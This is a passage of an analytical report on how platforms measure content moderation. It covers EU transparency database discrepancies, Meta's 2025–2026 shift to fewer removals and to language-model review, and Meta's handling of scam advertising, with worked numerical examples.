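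Compliance with the language requirement was poor. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven, although another passage of the study lists LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest by neither language nor country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Country figures are a weak substitute because national averages hide the mistakes a classifier makes with Arabic posts in Germany or Russian posts in Latvia. Figures for the official EU languages wouldn't show those mistakes either, since Arabic and Russian aren't among them.

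### The Transparency Database

Platforms must also send the EU a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision that restricts a user's content or account. The Commission publishes these records in its Transparency Database, which received 630 million from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025. In principle, the number of decisions in the database should match the number in a platform's own report. Trujillo and colleagues compared the actions that platforms had taken on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

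| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
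| X | None | 20.9 million |

Gaps this large make any error rate based on the totals unreliable. If Snapchat had reversed 10,000 of these actions, its restoration rate would be 0.05% using the total in its own report and 1.4% using the total in the database. For actions that followed users' reports of illegal content, the database had the larger total, with nearly 1.8 million compared with 2,961 in Snapchat's report.

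Researchers can't isolate automated mistakes in the database either. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. It also classified almost all of that content as synthetic media. X submitted its records a median of 31 days after the decision, and TikTok 18 days, though platforms must by law submit them "without undue delay".

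Earlier studies found many of the same problems when the database was new and again a year later. Trujillo and colleagues rated X's database records 1 out of 5 and its transparency report 4.67, and suspected that separate teams produce the two. They recommended clearer definitions of automation and automatic checks on the files before publication.

Better records would make the counts agree, but they wouldn't let outsiders recheck a removal, because the database contains no copy of the post. Davy sees more promise in Article 40 of the act, which lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data. Those data could include the precision and recall estimates that companies already use to run their systems.

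## Meta's shift to fewer removals, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech on Facebook and Instagram and make fewer mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrongful, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of items a day at the time, and at that error rate every million removals would have included 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes.

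The eighteen months that followed are probably the best public test of the trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations. The test is imperfect because Meta changed several things at once and later changed how it labelled its prevalence samples.

### What Meta changed

Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It looked for systems that made too many mistakes and turned them off while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers extra signals to make them more accurate.

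Meta would now rely more on users' reports to find less severe violations. It kept searching proactively for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. It also continued to hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers without waiting for a report.

At the same time, Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct, its new name for hate speech. According to the news agency UNB, the new rules cover direct attacks and dehumanising language but allow expressions of contempt or exclusion that Meta used to flag. Meta also ended its American fact-checking programme, but that doesn't directly affect the figures below because Meta has no prevalence figure for misinformation.

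These changes should affect the metrics differently:

| Change | Removals | Proactive rate | Wrongful removals | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software needs more confidence to remove a post | Fall | Falls | Fall | Rises |
| Milder violations wait for a user report | Fall | Falls | Probably fall | Rises |
| The rules forbid less | Fall | Unclear | Unclear | Falls |

Prevalence can therefore stay flat while users see more of what the old rules prohibited. Suppose hateful posts get all 50,000 violating views on the invented platform, and the platform drops a rule that covered 10,000 of those views. Posts that break the dropped rule now stay up and get 30,000 views, none of which count as violating. Views of posts that are still prohibited rise from 40,000 to 50,000 because of the higher threshold. Prevalence is 0.05% before and after, but measured by the old rules it rises to 0.08%.

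The end of 2024 is also an imperfect baseline, because Meta was already changing its proactive detection before the January changes could show up in the data. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) attributed a fall in the prevalence of nudity on both apps, and a rise in violent content on Instagram, to adjustments in that detection.

### The figures since late 2024

The table shows Facebook's results. "Steady" means Meta mentioned no notable change in its summary for the period, and "rose" and "fell" mean Meta described a change without giving a number. The table skips the first quarter of 2026 because Meta compared the second quarter with the end of 2025 in its summary for the first half of the year.

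| Facebook | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% | Rose | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Prevalence: bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | Steady | Rose | Steady | Steady |
| Prevalence: adult nudity and sexual activity | Fell | Steady | Steady | Rose | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
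| Prevalence: hateful conduct | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Hateful conduct removals | – | 3.4 million | Still low | – | – | – |
| Proactive rate: bullying and harassment | – | Fell | Fell | Fell | – | – |
| Precision, all policies | 80–90% | – | – | Over 90% | Similar | About 91% |

The precision figure for late 2024 is Meta's rough estimate for December. It covers Meta's removals generally, not just Facebook's, and leaves out spam attacks. On Instagram, precision was over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 and about 92% by mid-2026.

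Removals for hateful conduct fell 54%, from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, and bullying removals fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the 3.4 million removals were Facebook's fewest since 2018. EMARKETER describes that figure as the total for Facebook and Instagram, whereas Engadget attributes it to Facebook alone.

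Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in a single quarter, and its fake account removals fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. Both counts depend heavily on how active spammers are, so they are weaker evidence of a change in enforcement. Removals for organised hate also declined, which Meta attributed to a bug.

Meta appears to have kept up its search for the most severe violations. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* reported that Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found over 97% of them proactively. That fits the policy Meta announced, though neither number measures how much it missed.

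### Why removing less reduces mistakes

Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Engadget noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated that figure. In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* reported a reduction of more than 75% "on a weekly basis", and the company later claimed a reduction of over 90%.

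The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. A company that removes half as much with the same precision will therefore make half as many mistakes, without getting any better at recognising violations. The invented platform started with 3,000 removals, 300 of them wrongful. The table shows the precision it would need to reach each of Meta's three claimed reductions:

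| Removals after the change | Mistakes down 50% | Mistakes down 75% | Mistakes down 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (no fewer) | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |
| 1,500 (half) | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 750 (a quarter) | 80% | 90% | 96% |

If Meta's American removals fell by half, as some of its worldwide counts did, that alone would explain the first claim. The later claims would require either better precision or a much larger drop in removals. If American removals were only as accurate as Facebook's worldwide average in mid-2026, 91%, the invented platform would have to cut its removals by 89%, to about 330, to get down to 30 mistakes. Meta doesn't publish removal counts or precision for the United States alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction in mistakes came from greater accuracy.

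Meta's worldwide figures don't establish that removals on Facebook became much more accurate. The error rate had halved by the third quarter of 2025 if 20% of removals were wrong in December 2024, but it had hardly changed if 10% were. The counts of wrongful removals that Nightingale reported don't resolve the question, because Meta first published that measure for the third quarter of 2025.

Instagram's improvement is clearer. The share of its removals that were wrong fell from about 13% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% by mid-2026. Removing less content would not by itself lower that share, although a change in the mix of removals could.

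A change in the mix of removals can also hide progress. Suppose a platform makes 300 million spam removals with 95% precision and 50 million other removals with 70% precision, for an overall precision of 91.4%. Spam removals then halve with no change in precision, while precision on the other removals rises to 75%. Overall precision still falls to 90%, because spam makes up a smaller share of removals. Since Facebook's spam removals halved in early 2025, its overall precision may understate its progress on other policies.

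Social Media Today called Meta's announcement misleading because less enforcement inevitably produces fewer errors. This is a fair objection to treating the drop in errors as proof of better technology. But people whose harmless posts stay up benefit whatever the cause, and Meta had said openly that it was raising its thresholds for removal.

### Five explanations for violent content

Violent and graphic content is the best category for testing the trade-off, because its prevalence changed most and the January rewrite concerned hateful conduct. Its share of Facebook views roughly tripled, from about 650 views per million to about 2,050. Meta explained each change separately:

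| Quarter | Change on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Rise | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Rise | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Rise | Largely reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected labels |
| Q4 2025 | Fall | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | Rise | "Real world events" |

Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the strongest evidence of the trade-off in this period. Meta attributed the increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes, even though it had an incentive to say those efforts had no downside. It then took steps to limit the increase, including better enforcement guidance.

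Prevalence fell by about a fifth at the end of 2025, from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributes to adjustments to its detection software. If one quarter's adjustments could reduce prevalence that much, weaker detection earlier in the year could plausibly have caused a rise of similar size.

The explanation for the third quarter is harder to accept as the main cause. It is possible, since Meta reported in 2024 that better training of its labellers had raised the measured prevalence of violent content. But the figure rose from about 0.09% in the first quarter to 0.19–0.20% in the third. For new labels to explain the whole rise, reviewers would have had to mark about 2.2 times as many views of the same material as violating.

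If those extra labels were correct, the old reviewers had been missing more than half of the violations. Prevalence in late 2024 would then have been about 0.14%, not 0.06–0.07%, and the rise in early 2025 would have been about twice as many percentage points as Meta reported. If the extra labels were wrong, the newer figures are too high. The labels presumably had a smaller effect than this, because Meta said "largely" and had already blamed its own changes for the rise in the second quarter.

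In the first half of 2026, prevalence rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both apps. On Instagram it went from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributed the rise to events it didn't name. An event such as a war would affect both apps, so the parallel rise fits that explanation, but it fits a change in labelling equally well. The reports for this period were also the first due to reflect Meta's use of AI in measuring prevalence.

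Removal counts can help distinguish between the explanations. If people post more violent material and enforcement stays the same, removals and prevalence should rise together. If Meta requires more confidence before removing a post, removals should fall while prevalence rises. If only the labels in the prevalence sample change, removals should stay the same. Outsiders can look for these patterns in Maynard's *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent copy of Meta's quarterly figures from 2017 to 2025. The method isn't foolproof, because a bug or a faulty matching bank also changes the counts, and retrained reviewers may enforce the rules differently.

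The evidence suggests that enforcement weakened in the first half of 2025. Removals fell in several policy areas, violent content became more prevalent, and Meta accepted that its changes had contributed. For 2026, we can't tell from the prevalence figures whether changes reflect real events or a new way of labelling. Weekly figures by country would help, because a war or a massacre would affect the figures at a particular time and place, while a new labelling method would affect every country at once.

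The harm from the rise is also uncertain. Some violent footage documents wars and possible crimes, and the Oversight Board criticised Meta in 2023 for removing such material. Higher prevalence could mean that more people came across gore they didn't want to see, that more evidence of atrocities stayed online, or both.

### Bullying and hateful conduct

The prevalence of bullying rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Because the ranges meet at 0.07%, the true increase may have been tiny. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in sharing in March. There may well have been a spike, but that alone would probably have led to more removals, and EMARKETER's figures show 35% fewer than a year earlier.

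Bullying rose again in the third quarter, and Meta cited the same reviewer training it had cited for violent content. The proactive rate for bullying fell over the three quarters, by 20% according to Social Media Today, which didn't say whether it meant percentage points. It concluded that more users were seeing violating content, but that doesn't follow from the rate alone. The rate was bound to fall once Meta decided to wait for reports of milder violations.

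The published figures can't be used to assess how the January change affected hateful conduct. Removals more than halved in a year, but this could be because Meta forbade less, required more confidence before removing a post or searched less for violations, or because users posted less hate. Prevalence stayed steady, but reviewers now judge the samples by narrower rules.

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, mainly criticized the first report after the change on the grounds that its figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones. It argued that Meta should disclose how policy changes affect the figures. This is right, and Meta could easily measure the effect by having reviewers label the same sample under both sets of rules.

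The prevalence sample includes posts that no system has flagged. SMEX was therefore mistaken in its further claim that prevalence would understate the problem because Meta's systems now detect fewer violations. The main difficulty with prevalence is that Meta rewrote its rules, which changed what counts as a violation.

Meta changed its rules again in March 2026, announcing that it would remove content about Antifa and the conspiracy movement QAnon only when it came with signals of a threat. It also moved enforcement against conspiracy networks that incite violence to its policy on violence and incitement. Comparisons of violence and incitement figures from before and after the move will have the same problem.

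### The arguments over the change

The best argument for the change is the number of mistakes Meta was making. If up to a fifth of removals were wrong, many people were losing harmless posts so that Meta could catch mostly mild violations. Mike Masnick, who has long argued that large-scale moderation inevitably produces mistakes, saw some of the announcement as a reasonable recalibration. In *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, he wrote that people at Meta seemed to be recognising the same problem.

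Others welcomed the change on principle. A former member of Meta's content policy team wrote in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the change was consistent with a speech Zuckerberg gave in 2019. According to the article, people inside and outside Meta used the pandemic, the unrest after George Floyd's death and the 2020 election to push for more restrictions. FIRE, an American free speech group, welcomed Meta's recognition of the problems but doubted that its plans would necessarily solve them. FIRE also warned against driving people off the large platforms, because alternative platforms for like-minded people make polarisation much worse.

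Meta's data on penalties offer some support for leniency. The company lets users erase a first strike for a non-severe violation by completing a short course on the rules, and this had removed over two million strikes by mid-2025. Nearly half of the users who answered a question about their violation said they hadn't known the rule. Users have an obvious reason to claim ignorance, but many violations are probably not deliberate.

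The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) noted that many people saw the change as an attempt to appease Donald Trump's new administration. That may be true, but Meta's reasons for choosing a threshold don't affect whether it is the right one.

A stronger criticism is that the change benefits users whose posts Meta would have removed by mistake, while the harm falls mainly on the people attacked in the posts that stay up. Those posts include the violent threats against members of Congress that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted. Relying on user reports also shifts work to the victims. SMEX pointed out that reporting depends on each user's judgement and use of the tools, and that the Oversight Board had asked Meta to improve enforcement where people must report harassment themselves.

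On the published evidence, the change left up more posts that broke the rules, at least violent ones, and probably spared many harmless posts. Whether it was worth it depends on numbers that Meta hasn't published, above all how many correct removals it gave up for each mistake it avoided. Giving up two correct removals to avoid one mistake might be reasonable for mild insults, but few people would accept that for death threats.

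### Nudity: a better classifier or a changed measure

The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop of almost 30%. Meta credited its use of large language models "to close enforcement gaps". If Meta is right, a better classifier may have reduced missed violations without increasing wrongful removals, which changing the threshold alone could not do.

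Facebook's overall precision stayed at about 91%, which is encouraging but weak evidence that nudity removals stayed accurate. If nudity makes up a tenth of removals and its precision fell from 90% to 80%, overall precision would drop by only one percentage point. Without a separate precision figure for nudity, outsiders can't rule out that the models removed more of everything that looked like nudity.

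The fall could also come from using AI in measurement. A new labeller that marked three fewer views in every 10,000 as nudity would produce the whole drop. The fall would be misleading if the labeller missed real violations. If it avoided mistakes that people had been making, the new figure would be more accurate, but users would still be seeing as much nudity as before.

The prevalence of nudity on Instagram was 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta reported no notable change by mid-2026. If Meta had switched both apps to the same new labeller, and that labeller counted less content as nudity, Instagram's figure should have fallen too. The lack of a notable change favours Meta's explanation, since Meta may have used the models to close gaps that existed only on Facebook. But Meta hasn't said whether it labels content on the two apps in the same way, and Instagram's range is wide enough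 to hide a small fall.

Better enforcement therefore seems only slightly more likely as an explanation, because nudity figures have been unreliable throughout the period. Meta said that the rise on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025 came from better measurement, with "no actual increase in views". It gave much the same reason for the rises on both apps in the third quarter, and for Instagram's increase from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth. Since Meta attributed increases in three consecutive quarters to measurement, it should also show that measurement did not cause the decrease.

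### Language models take over review

Meta first used language models for limited tasks. In early 2025, it was training them on its rules and using them to take posts that were very probably harmless out of the review queue, which left reviewers more time for the rest. Meta said the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. By December 2025, they had done better in one test than Meta's existing software and reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities, a common scam tactic. Meta then planned to move to the new models over the next few years.

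In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on the outside companies that employ most of its moderators. AI models would take over repetitive work and people would keep the complex cases, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram* reported that people would still decide appeals against disabled accounts and referrals to the police. It also reported Meta's claim that the new systems understand 98% of the languages used online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. A system that understands a language can still apply the rules inaccurately in it, as the problems with Palestinian Arabic showed.

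The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that roughly half of human review requests had moved to language models. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents this as a share of staff rather than of review requests. A company can automate 90% of its simple decisions and still need many people for the rest, because difficult cases take longer.

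Meta claims that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they enforce its rules and find 10% more violations. If people had made all 3,000 removals on the invented platform, these improvements would change the results as follows:

| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 2,700 | 2,970 |
| Wrongful removals | 300 | 261 |
| Missed violations | 7,300 | 7,030 |
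| Precision | 90% | 92% |
| Recall | 27% | 30% |

Both kinds of error would fall, so this would be a real but modest improvement, not just another point on the same trade-off curve. The calculation assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals. If Meta also counts missed violations as mistakes, its two percentages partly measure the same improvement.

A model could make 13% fewer mistakes overall while doing much better on English spam and somewhat worse on Arabic political speech. Its mistakes may also be more uniform than human reviewers' mistakes, because a model that misreads a phrase is likely to misread it wherever it appears, including on appeal if the same model handles the appeal. According to The Decoder, Meta trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, so they may also have learned the reviewers' habitual errors.

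The Decoder reported in the same article that Meta had also changed models, telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Test results for one model don't necessarily apply to its replacement. Yet in a November 2026 statement, reproduced in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta still quoted the same 13% and 10%, now as the results of its "latest tests".

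Employees were much less positive. In June, one said that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that Meta had too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November, staff told the *Guardian* that the systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

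These employees see failures that Meta's averages leave out, but they also hear mostly about cases that went wrong, and some have watched colleagues lose their jobs. Meta has its own reasons to favour the models. The *Financial Times* expected them to save the company billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the motive. There is also a humane argument for automation. Heer cites the journalist Charles Arthur's observation that human moderators suffer from continually having to look at the worst material.

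No outside test has settled the disagreement. The EY audit that Meta published in 2022 predates both the precision figures and the use of language models for review. In a proper comparison, independent experts would recheck one random sample of removals made by people and another of removals made by the model. If 10% of the removals made by people are wrong, a 13% improvement would mean an error rate of 8.7% for the model. Detecting a difference that small would take at least 3,850 removals in each sample, and Meta would need additional samples of the same size for every language it wanted to check separately.

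## Scam advertising at Meta: when the visible number becomes the target

Advertisers pay Meta, so the company loses revenue when it bans one, even if the ban is correct. Advertising is therefore a good place to see how incentives affect both thresholds and metrics. The best evidence comes from internal documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The stories won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes them and Meta's replies.

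### What the documents estimated

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to one document, Meta showed an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. According to another, those ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

The last two figures are consistent if 15 billion is the number of times ads appeared on someone's screen. That would be about 5.5 trillion appearances a year at roughly $1.28 per thousand, a low but believable price.

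Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents presented "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, and said Meta had made it to check its planned spending on enforcement. He said Meta had since arrived at a lower figure, but declined to give it. In March 2026 David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, also gave no figure when reporters asked, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. He said the estimate included ads that didn't violate Meta's scam policies.

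That may well be true, but Meta's policies were narrow. Singapore's police had sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies. An estimate limited to rule-breaking ads would leave out about 112 of the 146 scams. So even if the 10.1% overstates violations, Meta's lower figure understates fraud.

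### Whose costs the 95% bar counts

According to the documents, Meta required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser for fraud. That threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. If the scores are calibrated, 94 of every 100 advertisers who score 94% are scammers and six are honest, and Meta would ban none of the 100.

A fairly high bar is reasonable because a ban can ruin an honest business that finds its customers through Facebook, but 19 to 1 is hard to defend if victims' losses count in full. Suppose a missed scammer takes $20,000 from victims and a wrongful ban costs an honest business $10,000. The bar should then be 10,000 ÷ 30,000, or 33%. A 95% bar would be justified only if the wrongful ban cost $380,000.

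When Meta misses a scammer, the victims bear the losses and Meta keeps the advertising revenue. That revenue alone would give Meta no reason to ban scammers. Since it does ban them, it must also consider other harms to its business, such as fines and lost trust. Agranovich said that scams are "bad for business" because they undermine trust in Meta and its advertising.

A November 2024 document said Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to another document. The November document also said Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, but Stone said this was not company policy.

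Meta was also more lenient with advertisers who spent more. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed active after more than 500 strikes. When software flagged an ad from one of Meta's main Chinese advertising agencies, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. This presumably prevented some wrongful removals, but according to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

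### Higher prices and a limit on lost revenue

Meta sells advertising space by auction, and it used "penalty bids" to make suspected scammers below the 95% bar pay more to win.

The effect on revenue depends on how advertisers respond. Suppose a scammer has been buying 1,000 appearances for $10, and Meta doubles the price. If the scammer now buys 400, Meta earns $8. If he buys 600, Meta earns $12, even though users see 40% fewer of his ads. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which resembles the case where the scammer buys 400.

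Like demotion, a higher price is milder than removal, but Meta collects the extra money. Once Meta has this option, the 95% bar implies a less extreme trade-off. If the higher price prevents half of a scammer's harm and costs an honest advertiser a quarter as much as a ban, the bar implies that a wrongful ban is about 13 times as bad as a missed scammer, rather than 19 times.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

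If managers did treat the $135 million as a limit, it created a perverse incentive. The cost rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but correct bans counted toward the limit just as wrongful ones did. With a more accurate classifier that found more scammers, the team would have reached the limit sooner. The $135 million was less than 4% of what Meta earned in six months from higher-risk scam ads. The team could have blocked a larger share of those ads before reaching the limit, because another advertiser usually buys the space.

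Meta's results in China suggest that it could have blocked much more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. One document linked the decision to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The figures don't show how many honest Chinese advertisers the crackdown hurt, so we can't tell from them whether 9% was the right level.

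### Cleaning up the ad library in Japan

Meta publishes a searchable Ad Library of the ads on its platforms. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, many of them fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser.

Meta removed more scam ads in Japan, but it also tried to reduce the number that regulators would find when they searched. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to search for scam ads. They repeatedly ran these searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent, from Meta's Ad Library as well as from Facebook and Instagram. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. In internal documents, Meta called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and said the aim was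 to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

Fumiaki Kobayashi, a ruling-party legislator, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. He may have been right, since Meta had also increased enforcement. Japan did not impose the verification rules Meta had feared, though Reuters could not show that the cleaner search results were the reason.

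The deletions protected some users, because the ads also disappeared from feeds. But the search results could improve much more than the feeds did. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country, users see each of them equally often, and regulators' usual searches find 500. If staff delete those 500, the searches find none, while users still see 95% as many scam ads as before.

Meta later used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords meant to match what local regulators might type. It also made searches show only active ads by default, which hid ads it had already blocked. Its systems rechecked every ad that appeared in a new search, which removed some scams Meta had missed but also meant that ads appearing in searches received more scrutiny than other ads.

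Stone called it "disingenuous" to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading. He said staff regularly checked the library because fewer scam ads there meant fewer on the platform. That inference is fair if the search results are a reasonable sample of all ads, but it no longer holds once staff have run the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found.

### Goodhart's law

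According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. The Japanese searches were a crude but useful test at first. They became much less useful once Meta had a particular reason to delete the ads that matched the search terms.

The law also applies when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams and other prohibited ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. The target is sensible, but the share can also fall because other revenue grows. Meta's total revenue was $164.5 billion in 2024 and over $200 billion in 2025. If the share had been 7.3% of $200 billion in 2025, it would have fallen by 28%, but revenue from those ads would have fallen by only about 12%, from $16.6 billion to $14.6 billion.

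A company that works towards such a target is trying to reduce the problem, but its measure is incomplete. The Japanese search effort differed because staff looked for the ads that regulators would see, rather than those that reached or defrauded the most people. The table compares this effort with other actions, assuming that regulators keep running the same searches.

| Action | Scam ads that regulators find | Scam ads that users see |
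|---|---|---|
| Delete the results of regulators' usual searches | Fall to almost none | Fall a little |
| Hide blocked ads from searches by default | Fall | No change |
| Verify advertisers in one country | Fall there | Fall there, may rise elsewhere |
| Ban more scammers worldwide | Fall | Fall |

Regulators could protect their test by changing the searches without warning, but a random sample of ad views would be better. Even if Meta deleted every violating item in one quarter's prevalence sample, the deletions would barely affect the next estimate, which would come from a different sample of views.

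### What 159 million removals leave out

Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It published the figures in March 2026 and promised more comprehensive data on fraud in later reports.

The count is a number of ads, while the 15 billion a day is the number of times users saw higher-risk ads, so comparing the two requires the average number of times users saw each scam ad that Meta missed. The table assumes that the rate of 15 billion a day continued throughout 2025, that both figures use the same definition of a scam, and that nobody saw the ads Meta removed.

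| Average appearances of a missed scam ad | Scam ads missed in the year | Share of scam ads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5 billion | 3% |
| 10,000 | 548 million | 23% |
| 100,000 | 55 million | 74% |

The same 159 million removals could therefore be a poor result or a fairly good one. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) cites an estimate by the Lithuanian research centre Debunk.org that Meta removed 5.9 million ads in 2025 following the centre's reports, and that these ads had a combined reach of about 2.34 billion. The average is only about 400 people per ad, but reach counts people rather than appearances, and the estimate covers only the advertisers that Debunk.org happened to investigate. It does show that ads can reach a very large audience before Meta removes them.

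A proactive rate like Meta's 92% is especially uninformative for fraud, because people who believe a scam ad have no reason to report it. If an ad with a faked celebrity video runs for a month and fools everyone who sees it, Meta can still count its removal as proactive.

Stone also cited a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. This is more informative than the removal count because it partly reflects what users notice. But reports also fall if scams become more convincing or if people give up on reporting, which they had some reason to do. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the about 100,000 valid reports users filed each week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta's goal was to reduce that to no more than 75%.

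Removal counts are also a poor way to compare companies. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that sued Meta in April 2026, contrasted the 134 million pieces of scam content Meta removed in 2025 with the 5.5 billion "bad advertisements" Google reportedly acted against in 2023. Google's figure covers bad ads in general, so it doesn't show that Google catches a larger share of scams.

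Money lost measures the harm from scam ads more directly, and the figures come mostly from outside Meta. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023. Loss figures have gaps too, because many victims never tell their bank or the police, and a scam can begin on Facebook and continue on another service.

### Verification in Taiwan and elsewhere

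Taiwan is the best test of advertiser verification, which Meta resisted in Japan. After a rise in investment scams, Taiwan's regulators required large platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and complied.

The fine made missed scams costly to Meta as well as to their victims, which lowered the threshold at which Meta should block an ad. If blocking an honest ad costs Meta $1,000 and letting a scam through costs it $180,000, it should block any ad with more than about a 0.6% chance of being a scam. Verifying advertisers is much better than blocking nearly everything, because it helps Meta tell which ones are honest.

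In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls after its stricter rules, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. Those figures cover only two types of scam, and the ministry had also introduced its own detection software and a public reporting site.

Some of the ads that Meta blocked in Taiwan went to users elsewhere. If an advertiser had chosen several countries, Meta's system showed its ads more often in those that didn't require verification. According to a document from March 2025, both the revenue and the harm moved, so Taiwan's figures could improve more than the world's. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with the criminal compounds behind many scams, some of which appear to have moved to new countries under pressure.

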